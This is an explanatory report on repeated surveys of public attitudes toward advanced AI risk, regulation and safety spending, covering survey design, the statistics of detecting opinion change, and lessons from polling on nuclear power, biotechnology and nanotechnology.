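# Repeated surveys of attitudes toward advanced AI risk, regulation and safety spending

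## What is a repeated survey of attitudes to AI risk?

A repeated survey of attitudes to AI risk asks a population the same questions about the dangers of artificial intelligence at intervals, so that researchers can compare the answers across years. These dangers range from lost jobs and online fraud to the possibility that very capable future systems escape human control and wipe out humanity. Pollsters were asking Americans about AI as early as 1987, but they have seldom repeated a question in the same words, which makes it hard to tell how opinion has changed.

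Monmouth University in New Jersey has twice asked people how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In spring 2015, its pollsters telephoned 1,005 American adults. *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2015) reported that 16% were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, or 44% in all. The pollsters put the identical question to 805 adults in January 2023, and Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) reported that 25% were very worried and 30% somewhat worried, or 55% in all. The share who were not worried at all fell from 27% to 16%.

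Monmouth's question measured worry, which rose by eleven points. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarised the result as 55% who "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat", but Monmouth didn't ask whether people believed that. A person can think the threat is possible without worrying about it, or put the odds at one in a thousand and still worry a great deal.

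The 11-point rise is probably too large to be sampling error alone, so the two polls are decent evidence that Americans were more worried in early 2023 than in 2015. They are poor evidence about the years in between, because they fit a slow climb from 2016 onward as well as a sudden jump in December 2022. So they don't show that ChatGPT caused the rise, although it came out two months before the later poll and 60% of respondents had heard of such products. Growing awareness of AI doesn't seem to explain much of the rise. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI went from 12% to 35%, but in both years they were about as worried as people who had heard little.

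The circumstances in which the question was asked also changed, though its wording did not. In 2015 seven in ten interviews took place on a landline, compared with about a third in 2023. The 2023 respondents were also asked about ChatGPT, students cheating with it and a federal regulator for AI just before the question on extinction. Those earlier questions may have influenced some answers, but nobody knows how many.

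### The basic terms

An *item* is one survey question with fixed wording and answer options, such as Monmouth's question about worry, which has four answers from "very" to "not at all". A *wave* is one round of fieldwork in a repeated survey. Monmouth's second wave ran from 26 to 30 January 2023.

Keeping the wording fixed matters a good deal. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites two British surveys from 2023 on whether AI brings more risks or more benefits. The Office for National Statistics found that 28% saw more risks and 43% saw risks and benefits as equal. In a survey for the government's technology department, 48% saw more risks, and only 14% chose neither more risks nor more benefits. The twenty-point gap in the share who saw more risks is nearly twice the change that Monmouth found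 over eight years, and most of it presumably comes from how much room each question left for a middle answer.

A *repeated cross-section* asks a new sample of people the same questions in each wave. Monmouth's polls are an example, although 84 of the 805 people in the 2023 wave were drawn from a pool of people who had taken its earlier polls. A *panel* surveys the same people in each wave. The Knowledge Media Research Center, a German institute, invited one group of people to take six surveys on how they use and view AI, and offered a ten-dollar bonus for finishing all six.

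A repeated cross-section shows the net change in opinion, but it takes a panel to show how many people changed their minds in each direction. ISER's *Longitudinal FAQs*, from a social research institute at the University of Essex, give the example of an unemployment rate that hardly moves from one year to the next while large numbers of people lose jobs and similar numbers find them. Monmouth's eleven-point rise in worry could mean that eleven in every hundred Americans started to worry and nobody stopped, or that thirty started and nineteen stopped. In the second case, opinion would be much less settled and easier to move back.

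Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of people they sample from. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a pool of roughly 10,000 adults, and many surveys go to only part of it, for example 5,000. A trend from such a pool usually compares the overall results of successive samples rather than the same people's answers over time.

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew Research Center approximates this by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and turning volunteers away. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who signed themselves up, usually online, for instance by clicking an advertisement offering rewards for surveys. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compares three samples of each kind with official figures on 28 subjects, such as employment and food stamps.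 The randomly recruited samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. There are no official figures on worry about AI, so nobody can check those attitudes the same way.

*Weighting* means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If adults under 35 make up 28% of the population but only 14% of the people who answer, the pollster gives each of them a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of about 0.84.

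The *margin of error* is half the width of the 95% interval that random sampling alone would produce around an estimate. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional body, gives the example of a governor with 58% approval and a margin of three points, whose true approval probably lies between 55% and 61%. The margin excludes every other source of error, including bad question wording, and according to AAPOR it does not apply to opt-in surveys. It is also larger for subgroups. A poll of 1,000 adults has a margin of about three points, but for a subgroup of 200 the margin is 6.9 points.

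Published margins of error are not always comparable from one survey to the next. Monmouth reported a margin of 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, but only the 2023 figure includes the extra uncertainty that weighting and sample design add. Calculated the 2015 way, the margin for the 805 interviews in 2023 would be about 3.5 points.

### What the questions measure

Surveys of "attitudes to AI risk" measure at least seven different things, and Monmouth's AI questions covered four of them.

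| What the item measures | A question of that kind | Monmouth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about recent developments in AI? | "A lot": 12% in 2015, 35% in 2023 |
| Worry | How worried are you that AI could threaten human existence? | Very or somewhat: 44% in 2015, 55% in 2023 |
| Judged likelihood of harm | How likely is it that AI causes human extinction within 50 years? | No item |
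| Expected benefit | Will AI do more good than harm? | More good: 11% in 2015, 9% in 2023 |
| Policy preference | Should a federal agency regulate AI? | In favour: 55% in 2023, no item in 2015 |
| Spending preference | Should the government spend more or less on AI safety? | No item |
| Salience | Which issues matter most to you? | No item |

In this report, AI safety spending means public or company money for research, testing and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take.

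A hospital nurse might follow AI news closely and expect the technology to save many of her patients. She might put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% but still worry about it because she has children. She might want a federal agency to license AI systems, but be unwilling to move any money from the hospital budget to AI safety research, and vote based on housing costs. She would score high on awareness, worry, expected benefit and support for regulation, but low on perceived probability of extinction, willingness to fund safety research and the importance of AI to her vote. A survey with only one question could classify her as alarmed or relaxed, depending on which of these it measured.

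Across whole populations, worry about AI can also vary separately from support for regulation and from knowledge of AI. In Monmouth's 2023 wave, adults under 35 were the least worried age group, at 46%, but by far the most likely to want a federal regulator, at 76%, compared with just under half of older adults. Using worry as a proxy for support for regulation would have ranked the age groups in reverse order. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compared polls from 2021 and 2023 and found that Americans had become warier of AI although their knowledge of it had not changed.

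Salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds, is the easiest of the seven to overlook. In a poll of 20,810 American adults, YouGov found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race, but in a follow-up poll at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. Ranking causes of extinction is also different from ranking what people want their government to work on. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that partly replicated YouGov's work in April 2023, measured worry about AI separately from how likely people thought extinction was over 10 and 50 years, which few surveys did at the time.

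### Who runs them

Which of these things a survey measures depends a lot on who pays for it. Polling firms such as YouGov, Ipsos and Morning Consult earn their money from clients, and a newsworthy question about AI also brings them publicity, so they have a reason to prefer short questions that produce strong headlines.

Universities want publishable data, and some also want attention. In *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute*, Monmouth's president, Leahy (2025), credited the pollsters with raising the university's profile but announced that he was closing the institute, effective July 2025. He wrote that polling had become harder and more expensive, and that the institute's public mission no longer fitted the university's goals. Monmouth's series on extinction worry therefore stops at two waves, unless another pollster repeats the question with the same wording.

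Government departments want to know what the public thinks of a technology while they make policy on it. Britain's business department tracked awareness of AI and feelings about its impact from 2019 to 2022, another official tracker ran three waves between 2021 and 2023, and by early 2025 the Office for National Statistics was asking about AI in a fortnightly survey. These trackers cover awareness, use and the perceived balance of risks and benefits well, which a department can act on with an information campaign or a consultation.

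Advocacy groups want evidence to show legislators. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for government action on AI risk, worked with YouGov on several polls in 2023. Such a group has a reason to ask about policy and to publicise the answers that help its case, so the wording of its questions deserves closer reading than its headline results, though the fieldwork may be sound. Forecasting institutes mostly survey experts and practised forecasters. They want probabilities that something will happen by a given date, so that the forecasts can later be checked against events.

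### How much repeated measurement exists

Dreksler and colleagues drew on the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE), a database that a Purdue University laboratory built with partners at three other universities. It holds 1,872 items from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, 189 of which surveyed the general public.

The sampling in this literature is weak. Of the 112 studies that the reviewers could classify, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or weights. Of the questions, 88% concerned what people know or think about AI and only 4% what they feel, so worry questions like Monmouth's are rarer than one might guess from the headlines. In AI SHARE, 174 of the 189 public surveys come from academic publications, so the dataset probably misses many commercial polls. Its coverage also ends just as public interest took off,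 and Schiff, one of its makers, lists it as still under development.

The reviewers found little research on how attitudes change over time. They knew of remarkably few trackers that regularly polled representative samples about AI, and they pointed to the lack of dependable long-term funding. The richest series came from Germany, where the MeMo:KI project questioned about a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) described a "striking lack of high-quality longitudinal data" in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a shorter piece by almost the same team for the Brookings Institution. They urged governments and research institutions to invest in trackers with standard questions. They also complained that surveys ask about the same subject over different time spans, such as five years in one and a lifetime in another,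 so their results cannot be compared.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share was 52% in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Six waves from a randomly recruited pool make a real series, and a better one than Monmouth's. The GovAI review therefore slightly overstates the gap when it says that, to its authors' knowledge, the United States has no longitudinal tracker of AI attitudes. The Brookings piece makes the safer claim that there is no comprehensive and long-running one. Pew's series is a single question about daily life, and a respondent who picks "more concerned" may be thinking of extinction or may just be frustrated with customer-service chatbots.

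## What did repeated surveys on earlier technologies show?

Few survey questions about AI have been repeated over many years, but pollsters have tracked American opinion on nuclear power since the 1970s and European opinion on biotechnology since 1991. They also asked about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, when about half the public had never heard of it. Researchers can use these older surveys to answer questions that are still hard to settle for AI, such as how much of a sudden rise in worry remains a year and a half later.

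### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American polling firm Harris had already been asking whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear power plants, and it repeated the question several times over the next ten months. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a Resources for the Future review of more than forty polls from that period, tracks supporters' lead over opponents.

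| When Harris asked | Lead of supporters over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

A lead makes opinion look more volatile than it is, because it changes by two points for every one percent of people who switch sides. The fall from 26 points to 12 means that after nine months about seven in every hundred Americans had moved into opposition. A little over half of the initial drop remained by then. The lead dipped again when the official inquiry into the accident published its report, so a pollster who looked only in August would have thought opinion had nearly recovered.

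Opinion had also started to turn before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't explain the whole decline. Supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by October 1978 the ratio was two to one. That month, 56% of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% were in favour, a sharp reversal from earlier years. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the local question shortly after the accident and got almost the same answers.

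Some pollsters asked people whether the accident had changed their minds, which gives a much bigger number than comparing repeated surveys. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a Cambridge Reports poll in which 42% said it made them less inclined to support nuclear power. Harris's figures imply a net shift of at most about 12 or 13 percentage points. Many of the 42% presumably opposed nuclear power already, and the accident gave them one more reason.

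Oddly, people's views of safety barely changed. In the week after the accident, 30% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", two points more than in October 1978. The share who called them very or somewhat safe also rose, from 64% to 67%. Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed. Optimists could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while pessimists thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

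Question wording affected people's answers more than the accident did. Twelve of the questions linked new plants to a statement about safety, and opposition varied by 40 points depending on how reassuring the statement was. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% would have objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

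In Germany, France and Britain, opposition rose only briefly after Three Mile Island. Chernobyl, the far worse accident in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, had a longer effect in at least one European country. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports surveys of the same Dutch citizens two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. Their attitudes turned against nuclear energy in the first month and softened over the next five, but at the end of 1987 they were still more antinuclear than before the accident.

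*The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* surveyed the same 286 people five times between December 1986 and October 1988. The average attitude was considerably more stable than individual attitudes, so the average alone would understate how much people changed their minds. Supporters of nuclear power changed their minds more than opponents did, and they were also more ambivalent about its risks and benefits. So even when most people support a technology, their views may be less stable than those of its opponents.

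*Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* compares the answers that 69 Washington State residents living near a nuclear plant gave five months before Chernobyl and one month after it. They thought and talked about the plant more often after Chernobyl (higher salience, in the terms used for AI surveys), but there was no significant change in how likely they thought an accident was. With only 69 respondents, the researchers could have missed a small or moderate change.

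The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 affected opinion abroad unevenly. *Reconciling nuclear risk*, a study of British attitudes, reports that opinion in Sweden, France and the UK shifted only moderately or temporarily, because supporters kept their positive view despite the news. In the United States, Gallup didn't find a majority against nuclear energy until 2016. Common Dreams (2016) reported that opposition had risen from 43% to 54% in a year, while support had fallen from 51% to 44%. No reactor melted down during that year, yet support fell by fifteen points among Republicans, to 53%, and by eight among Democrats, to 34%.

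Opinion has since moved a long way towards support for nuclear energy. Bisconti (2025), in *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, reported that 72% of Americans favoured it and 28% opposed it, whereas the two sides had been about even in the same series four decades earlier. That shift is larger than the shift away from support that Harris measured after Three Mile Island. Gallup's 44% comes from a separate series, so the gap between 44% and 72% is not a measured trend.

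Concern about climate change may be one reason. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argued around the turn of the century that concern about global warming had made a nuclear revival look more promising than it had for decades. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* gives this some support. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of Europeans who expected nuclear energy to improve their way of life rose from 32% to 39%, and optimism about wind and solar power also rose. Still, people who were optimistic about solar power split almost evenly on nuclear power, 46% to 42%, so worry about the climate can't be the whole explanation.

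### Biotechnology

The 2010 survey was the seventh in a Eurobarometer series on biotechnology that began in 1991. The Eurobarometer is the European Commission's regular programme of opinion surveys. The social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues designed the questionnaire, which interviewers put to 30,800 people in 32 countries.

Since 1991, Eurobarometer interviewers have used the same central question to ask people whether a technology will improve our way of life in the next 20 years, have no effect, or make things worse. They accept "don't know" but don't offer it. The question covers a changing list of technologies, so the Eurobarometer team can compare attitudes toward biotechnology over time and with attitudes toward computers or nuclear energy.

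The optimism index is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the percentage who gave an opinion. In 2010, 53% of Europeans were optimistic about biotechnology, 20% were pessimistic and 7% expected no effect, so the index was 33 divided by 80, or about 41 on a scale from −100 to 100. The index for nanotechnology works out higher, at about 52, even though only 41% were optimistic about it, because the 40% who had no opinion are left out of the calculation.

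The designers also tested how their wording affected answers. From 1991 to 2005 they used a *split ballot*, asking a random half of the sample about "biotechnology" and the other half about "genetic engineering". Because the halves were chosen at random, any gap between their answers too large to be chance comes from the wording. In 2010 the team combined the terms into "biotechnology and genetic engineering", and in the same wave the share of pessimists rose from 12% to 20%. The new wording could explain some of that rise, but pessimism about nanotechnology doubled from 5% to 10% over the same period, so part of the change was probably real.

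Optimism about biotechnology also fluctuated. In the UK, the index fell from 53 in 1991 to 5 in 1999, then recovered to 50 by 2005. Someone who saw only the 1991 and 2005 results would conclude that optimism had barely changed. The European Commission describes the 1990s as a crisis of confidence in technology and regulation, after mad cow disease and contaminated blood.

Support for genetically modified (GM) food didn't recover in the same way. The table gives the share of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged.

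| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Denmark | 33% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 32% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

In 2010, 23% of Europeans surveyed, including those without an opinion, supported GM food and 61% opposed it. Medical biotechnology had much more support. In the same survey, 63% approved of research on stem cells from human embryos, 64% of gene therapy, and 58% of putting human genes into animals to grow organs for transplant. In 1996, Europeans had been more critical of such transplants than of GM food.

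The gap between medical uses and GM food is smaller than it looks, because the medical questions offered the answer "approve as long as this is regulated by strict laws" and the GM food question did not. Only 12% approved of embryo research without special laws. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* gives better evidence that people distinguish medical uses from GM food. It compared seven uses of biotechnology on the same four ratings: useful, risky, acceptable and worth encouraging. Europeans were very positive about genetic tests and medicines, neutral about GM crops, and opposed to GM food.

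The main reason seems to be that people saw medical uses as beneficial, and saw GM food as unsafe and useless to them. In the 2010 survey, perceived safety was by far the strongest predictor of support for GM food, ahead of perceived benefit, fairness and a sense that it was unnatural. The survey also described apples given a gene from another species so that they needed less pesticide. Similar shares of people called the apples (78%) and GM food (76%) unnatural, but 55% thought the apples wouldn't harm the environment, compared with 30% for GM food. Even so, support was only 33% for the apples, compared with 27% for GM food. Support was 55% when the gene came from a wild apple instead, so staying within the species raised support much more than reducing pesticide use did.

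Distrust of companies can't be the main reason people didn't support GM food, because trust in the biotechnology industry recovered strongly after 1999 while support kept falling in most countries. Ignorance can't be the main reason either, since most people with a science degree didn't support GM food.

### Nanotechnology

Pollsters began asking about nanotechnology before many people had formed an opinion of it. *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies* (2009), by Terre Satterfield and colleagues, pooled 22 surveys from the preceding decade. People who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one, but 44% weren't sure. Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech* stressed that these views could still easily change.

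People who knew more about nanotechnology also liked it more. That could mean support would grow as the public learned about the technology, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues, tested this in an experiment with 1,862 American adults, comparing people who read balanced information about risks and benefits with people who read none.

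The information divided people according to their values and did not make them more favourable overall. People with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, came to see more risk, while those with pro-commerce values came to see more benefit. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that pollsters who credited familiarity for favourable views had been "confusing cause with effect", since people who are keen on technology learn about new technologies first.

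The experiment is good evidence of how people respond to information in one sitting, but weaker evidence of how a country's attitudes change over years. In 2010 more than half of Europeans still hadn't heard of nanotechnology, and the share of "don't know" answers was about the same as in 2005, so most people apparently never got the information that was expected to divide them.

It's also unclear how many people already had an opinion. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reported that about 80% of Kahan's subjects had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 90% immediately gave a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. That is hard to reconcile with the 44% who were unsure in Satterfield's surveys. Kahan's team took the quick answers as evidence of a gut reaction. A simpler possibility is that people pick an answer when the question makes it awkward not to.

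### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The biotechnology surveys offer the most relevant lesson for AI. In 2010, a majority of Europeans were optimistic about biotechnology in general, but 61% opposed GM food. A survey with only the general question would not have shown that opposition. A single question about "AI", such as Pew's, has the same weakness, since someone can welcome AI that reads medical scans and want to ban AI weapons. Surveys of AI risk therefore need separate questions about different uses, with the same answer options so that the answers can be compared.

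The lesson from nuclear accidents partly applies to AI. Opinion can jump after an accident, drift back and then harden again, so a poll taken in the first month is a poor guide to opinion in the second year. To measure the effect of an AI accident, pollsters need to have asked a question before it happened and to keep asking it for at least eighteen months. But Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were years apart, which gave opinion time to settle. AI incidents can come within weeks of each other, as they did in 2026, which makes it hard to separate the lasting effect of one from the initial reaction to the next.

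Daily use is a bigger difference between AI and nuclear power. Almost nobody operates a reactor, so people judge nuclear power largely from the news and from how much they trust those in charge. Many people use AI at work or at home, so they can also judge it from their own experience. This might make their opinions about chatbots more stable, but it probably does much less for their opinions about human extinction, which no one can learn about from using a chatbot. Monmouth's polls are consistent with this, since worry hardly depended on how much people had heard about AI. Users who find AI both helpful and alarming may also resemble the ambivalent supporters of nuclear power, who changed their minds more often than opponents did.

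Changes in attitudes are harder to interpret for AI than for GM food. GM food was much the same kind of product in 2010 as in 1996, so the fall in French support from 43% to 16% mostly reflects a change in opinion. But "AI" meant something quite different to most people in 2021 than in 2026, so the rise in Pew's "more concerned" share over those years may reflect new opinions of the same thing or opinions of a new thing.

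The closest precedent is the Eurobarometer's item on computers and information technology. Its wording hardly changed between 1991 and 2010, while the technology went from desktop machines to smartphones. The index stayed near 80 for most of that time and slipped slightly at the end. Gaskell's team suggested that people get used to each advance and stop being impressed by it. Concern about AI has risen instead, so it isn't safe to predict that people will get used to it. A survey can partly correct for changes in the technology by describing a specific system and keeping that description fixed, though the description will eventually sound dated.

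Opinion about nanotechnology is a useful guide mainly to opinion about AI safety spending or the licensing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), because few people have had reason to think about either. It's a poor guide to opinion about AI as a whole, which most people have now heard of. Pollsters should expect many respondents to be unsure about safety spending and licensing, and should let them say so. They also need to be careful with background information. If Kahan's result applies to AI, a balanced paragraph before the question could divide respondents according to their values, and a pollster who added one between two waves would record polarisation caused by the questionnaire.

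## How can a real change in opinion be told from noise?

If a pollster put the same question to two random samples of 1,000 people on the same day, the results would usually differ by a point or two, and about one time in twenty by more than four. So a three-point rise in worry about AI between two such surveys may not reflect a real change in opinion. Whether a change is large enough to believe depends mostly on how many people answered and whether the same people answered both times.

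### Comparing two separate samples

The *standard error* of an estimate measures how far chance typically throws it off. For the difference between two independent waves, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave a particular answer in each wave, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who took part. The two terms add up because chance can push the first wave down and the second one up.

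Suppose about half of 1,000 people say they're worried in each wave. The variance of each wave's estimate is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.00025. The two variances add up to 0.0005, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points, for the difference between waves. If opinion hasn't moved, the difference stays within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time, so a change has to exceed about 4.4 points to count as statistically significant.

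Two common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Some people compare the change with the published margin of error, 3.1 points for a sample of this size, and accept too many changes as real. Others check whether the two 95% intervals overlap, which is too strict because the intervals overlap until the change passes 6.2 points.

Weighting raises the threshold, and many published polls ignore this and understate their margins of error, according to Langer Research's online calculator, *MoE Machine*. The *design effect* is the factor by which weighting and sample design inflate the variance of an estimate. The part due to weighting can be estimated as the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. In the earlier example, where under-represented young adults get a weight of 2 and everyone else 0.84, the design effect is about 1.16, so 1,000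 interviews are as precise as about 860 unweighted ones. With a design effect of 1.5, they are only as precise as 667, and the threshold for a change rises from the unweighted 4.4 points to 5.4.

Monmouth's 11-point rise in worry, from 44% to 55%, passes this test. The threshold for its two samples is 4.6 points without any design effect. Monmouth's published 2023 margin of error implies a design effect of about 2.7, and the threshold would be 7.6 points if the 2015 wave had the same design effect.

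A change in a lead has to be even larger to be distinguished from noise. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of two election polls, each with a margin of three points for a single candidate, in which a lead grows from five points to eight. The margin for that three-point change is eight points, so the lead may have shrunk by as much as five points or grown by as much as eleven. The same problem applies to changes in the gap between supporters and opponents of an AI policy.

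If opinion really changes by 4.4 points, two polls with a 4.4-point threshold will miss it about half the time, because chance pushes the measured change below the threshold. Opinion has to change by about 6.3 points for the polls to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so "no significant change" between two waves of 1,000 people is weak evidence that opinion stayed the same. Larger samples lower the threshold slowly, and it takes about 4,800 people per wave to bring it down to two points.

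Some changes that pass the threshold are false alarms. If a questionnaire has 20 items and opinion hasn't moved on any of them, on average one will still show a significant change. In very large samples, real but trivial changes also pass. With two waves the size of YouGov's poll of 20,810 adults, a one-point change would be significant. Pew Research Center advises readers to look at a series of polls instead of any two, since a gradual rise can be good evidence of a trend even when no single step is significant.

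### Asking the same people again

A panel lowers the threshold for detecting a real change because people tend to answer similarly from one wave to the next. If the first wave happens to include too many worried people, the second includes most of the same worried people, so the excess largely cancels out. Lundquist of Statistics Sweden explains that the variance of a change depends on the variance of each wave and the covariance between them. When the waves have the same size and similar results, the variance of the change is that for two independent samples multiplied by one minus the correlation between people's two answers.

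With a correlation of 0.6, the variance in the example falls from 0.0005 to 0.0002, and the threshold falls from 4.4 points to about 2.8. A pollster who surveyed new people each time would need 2,500 per wave to reach the same threshold. The table shows what a correlation of 0.6 looks like among 1,000 people.

| | Worried in wave 2 | Not worried in wave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried in wave 1 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
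| Not worried in wave 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Half the sample is worried in each wave, so the net change is zero. The gross change is the 200 people, a fifth of the sample, who switched their answers. Only these switchers add noise to the estimate of change, which is why a panel is more precise than two separate samples. For the net change to be statistically significant, the two groups of switchers must differ enough in size, for example 114 people who started worrying and 86 who stopped.

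Some apparent switchers may never have changed their minds. Suppose everyone's opinion is fixed, but in each wave each person has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box. Then 18% will seem to have switched, almost as many as in the table. Such mistakes distort the net change much less. At the same error rate, a real net change would look a fifth smaller than it is.

Noise can produce a lot of apparent change, even when a survey asks about plain facts. *Longitudinal surveys methodology* (Lynn, 2005) describes an experiment in which British interviewers asked working people about their jobs roughly 16 months after a previous interview. When interviewers asked about occupation afresh, 53% of people seemed to have changed occupation. When they read out the earlier answer and asked whether it still applied, only 24% did. Even among people who had reported no change of job, 37% seemed to have a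 new occupation when asked afresh.

A third wave of the survey can help separate real changes in opinion from mistakes. People who really changed their minds will mostly give the new answer again, while people who ticked the wrong box will mostly go back to the old one. This is a better check than reading out people's earlier opinions on AI, which is risky because many might repeat them just to seem consistent.

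### What panels cost

Panels lose members over time, which is called attrition. If nine in ten members respond to each new wave and nobody who leaves comes back, 59% of the original sample remains by the sixth wave. The trend becomes misleading if the people who leave differ from those who stay, for instance because people with little interest in AI tire of questions about it. Weighting can correct for the loss of young people or renters, but it's much harder to correct for the loss of people uninterested in AI.

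Earlier interviews can also change later answers, an effect called conditioning. Lynn gives the example of unemployed people who learn about a way of looking for work from the first interview and then try it. Other respondents learn that answering "no" brings more questions, so next time they say "yes". In a panel on AI risk, someone who had never thought about human extinction might read about it after the first wave and come back either more worried or less worried.

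In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) tested whether taking repeated surveys changed how members of Pew's standing pool of respondents answered. After a survey on news habits in November 2019, they randomly chose 1,000 members to receive no more questions on the subject for most of the following year, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. Both groups then answered some of the original questions again. In the group that had received fewer surveys, 57% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% in the other group.

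The researchers concluded that conditioning does little harm. Repeated interviews hadn't made people more politically engaged, and the lower figure probably meant that experienced members felt less need to impress the pollster. That's plausible, but they acknowledge that tired or hurried respondents could produce the same pattern. Either way, the seven-point gap can distort trends. If members of a pool become more experienced from wave to wave, interest in current affairs will seem to fall even if nobody's habits have changed.

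The test also covered news and party politics, which most adults had thought about before they joined. Conditioning could be stronger for a subject like AI safety spending, which people may not have considered before the survey. NORC's *Panel Conditioning* (2023), a brief from a research organisation that runs its own standing panel, argues that good management can control the risk.

One remedy is a *refreshment sample*, in which researchers recruit new people to replace those who left. Pew did this about once a year between 2014 and 2020. Researchers can also compare the newcomers with existing members. If the two groups answer the same item differently in the same wave, even after weighting, then attrition or conditioning has probably affected the existing group.

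Another remedy is a *rotating panel*, in which each person stays for a fixed number of waves and is then replaced. Menard (2008), in *Introduction*, gives the National Crime Victimization Survey in the United States as an example. This design keeps part of the gain in precision. The table compares the change needed for significance when each wave has 1,000 people, opinion is near 50% and the correlation between a person's answers across waves is 0.6.

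| Who takes part in the second wave | Change needed | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only new people | 4.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Half new people, half returning | 3.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Only returning people | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |

A rotating panel is probably the best compromise for measuring attitudes to AI. It shows how many people change their answers, and nobody stays long enough to become practised at answering questions about AI.

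### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

A small panel can show convincingly that people changed their answers without showing why, or whether anyone else would do the same. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The event took about an hour.

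In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members, before and after the event, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. Of these, 29 chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

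Chance is a poor explanation for the shift. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 would have gone up only about once in 17,000 tries. The study could detect the shift only because the same people answered twice. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose 8 points, from 57% to 65%, but with two separate samples of 89 people, the rise would have had to exceed 14 points to be statistically significant.

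But it's not clear how much of the shift came from the arguments. There was no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The two surveys were also so close together that people could remember their first answers. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 had no matching second one. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the true shift was smaller than the one measured.

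Even if the talk persuaded people, the six-point rise can't be generalized to the public, because the audience had chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a national YouGov poll in 2023.

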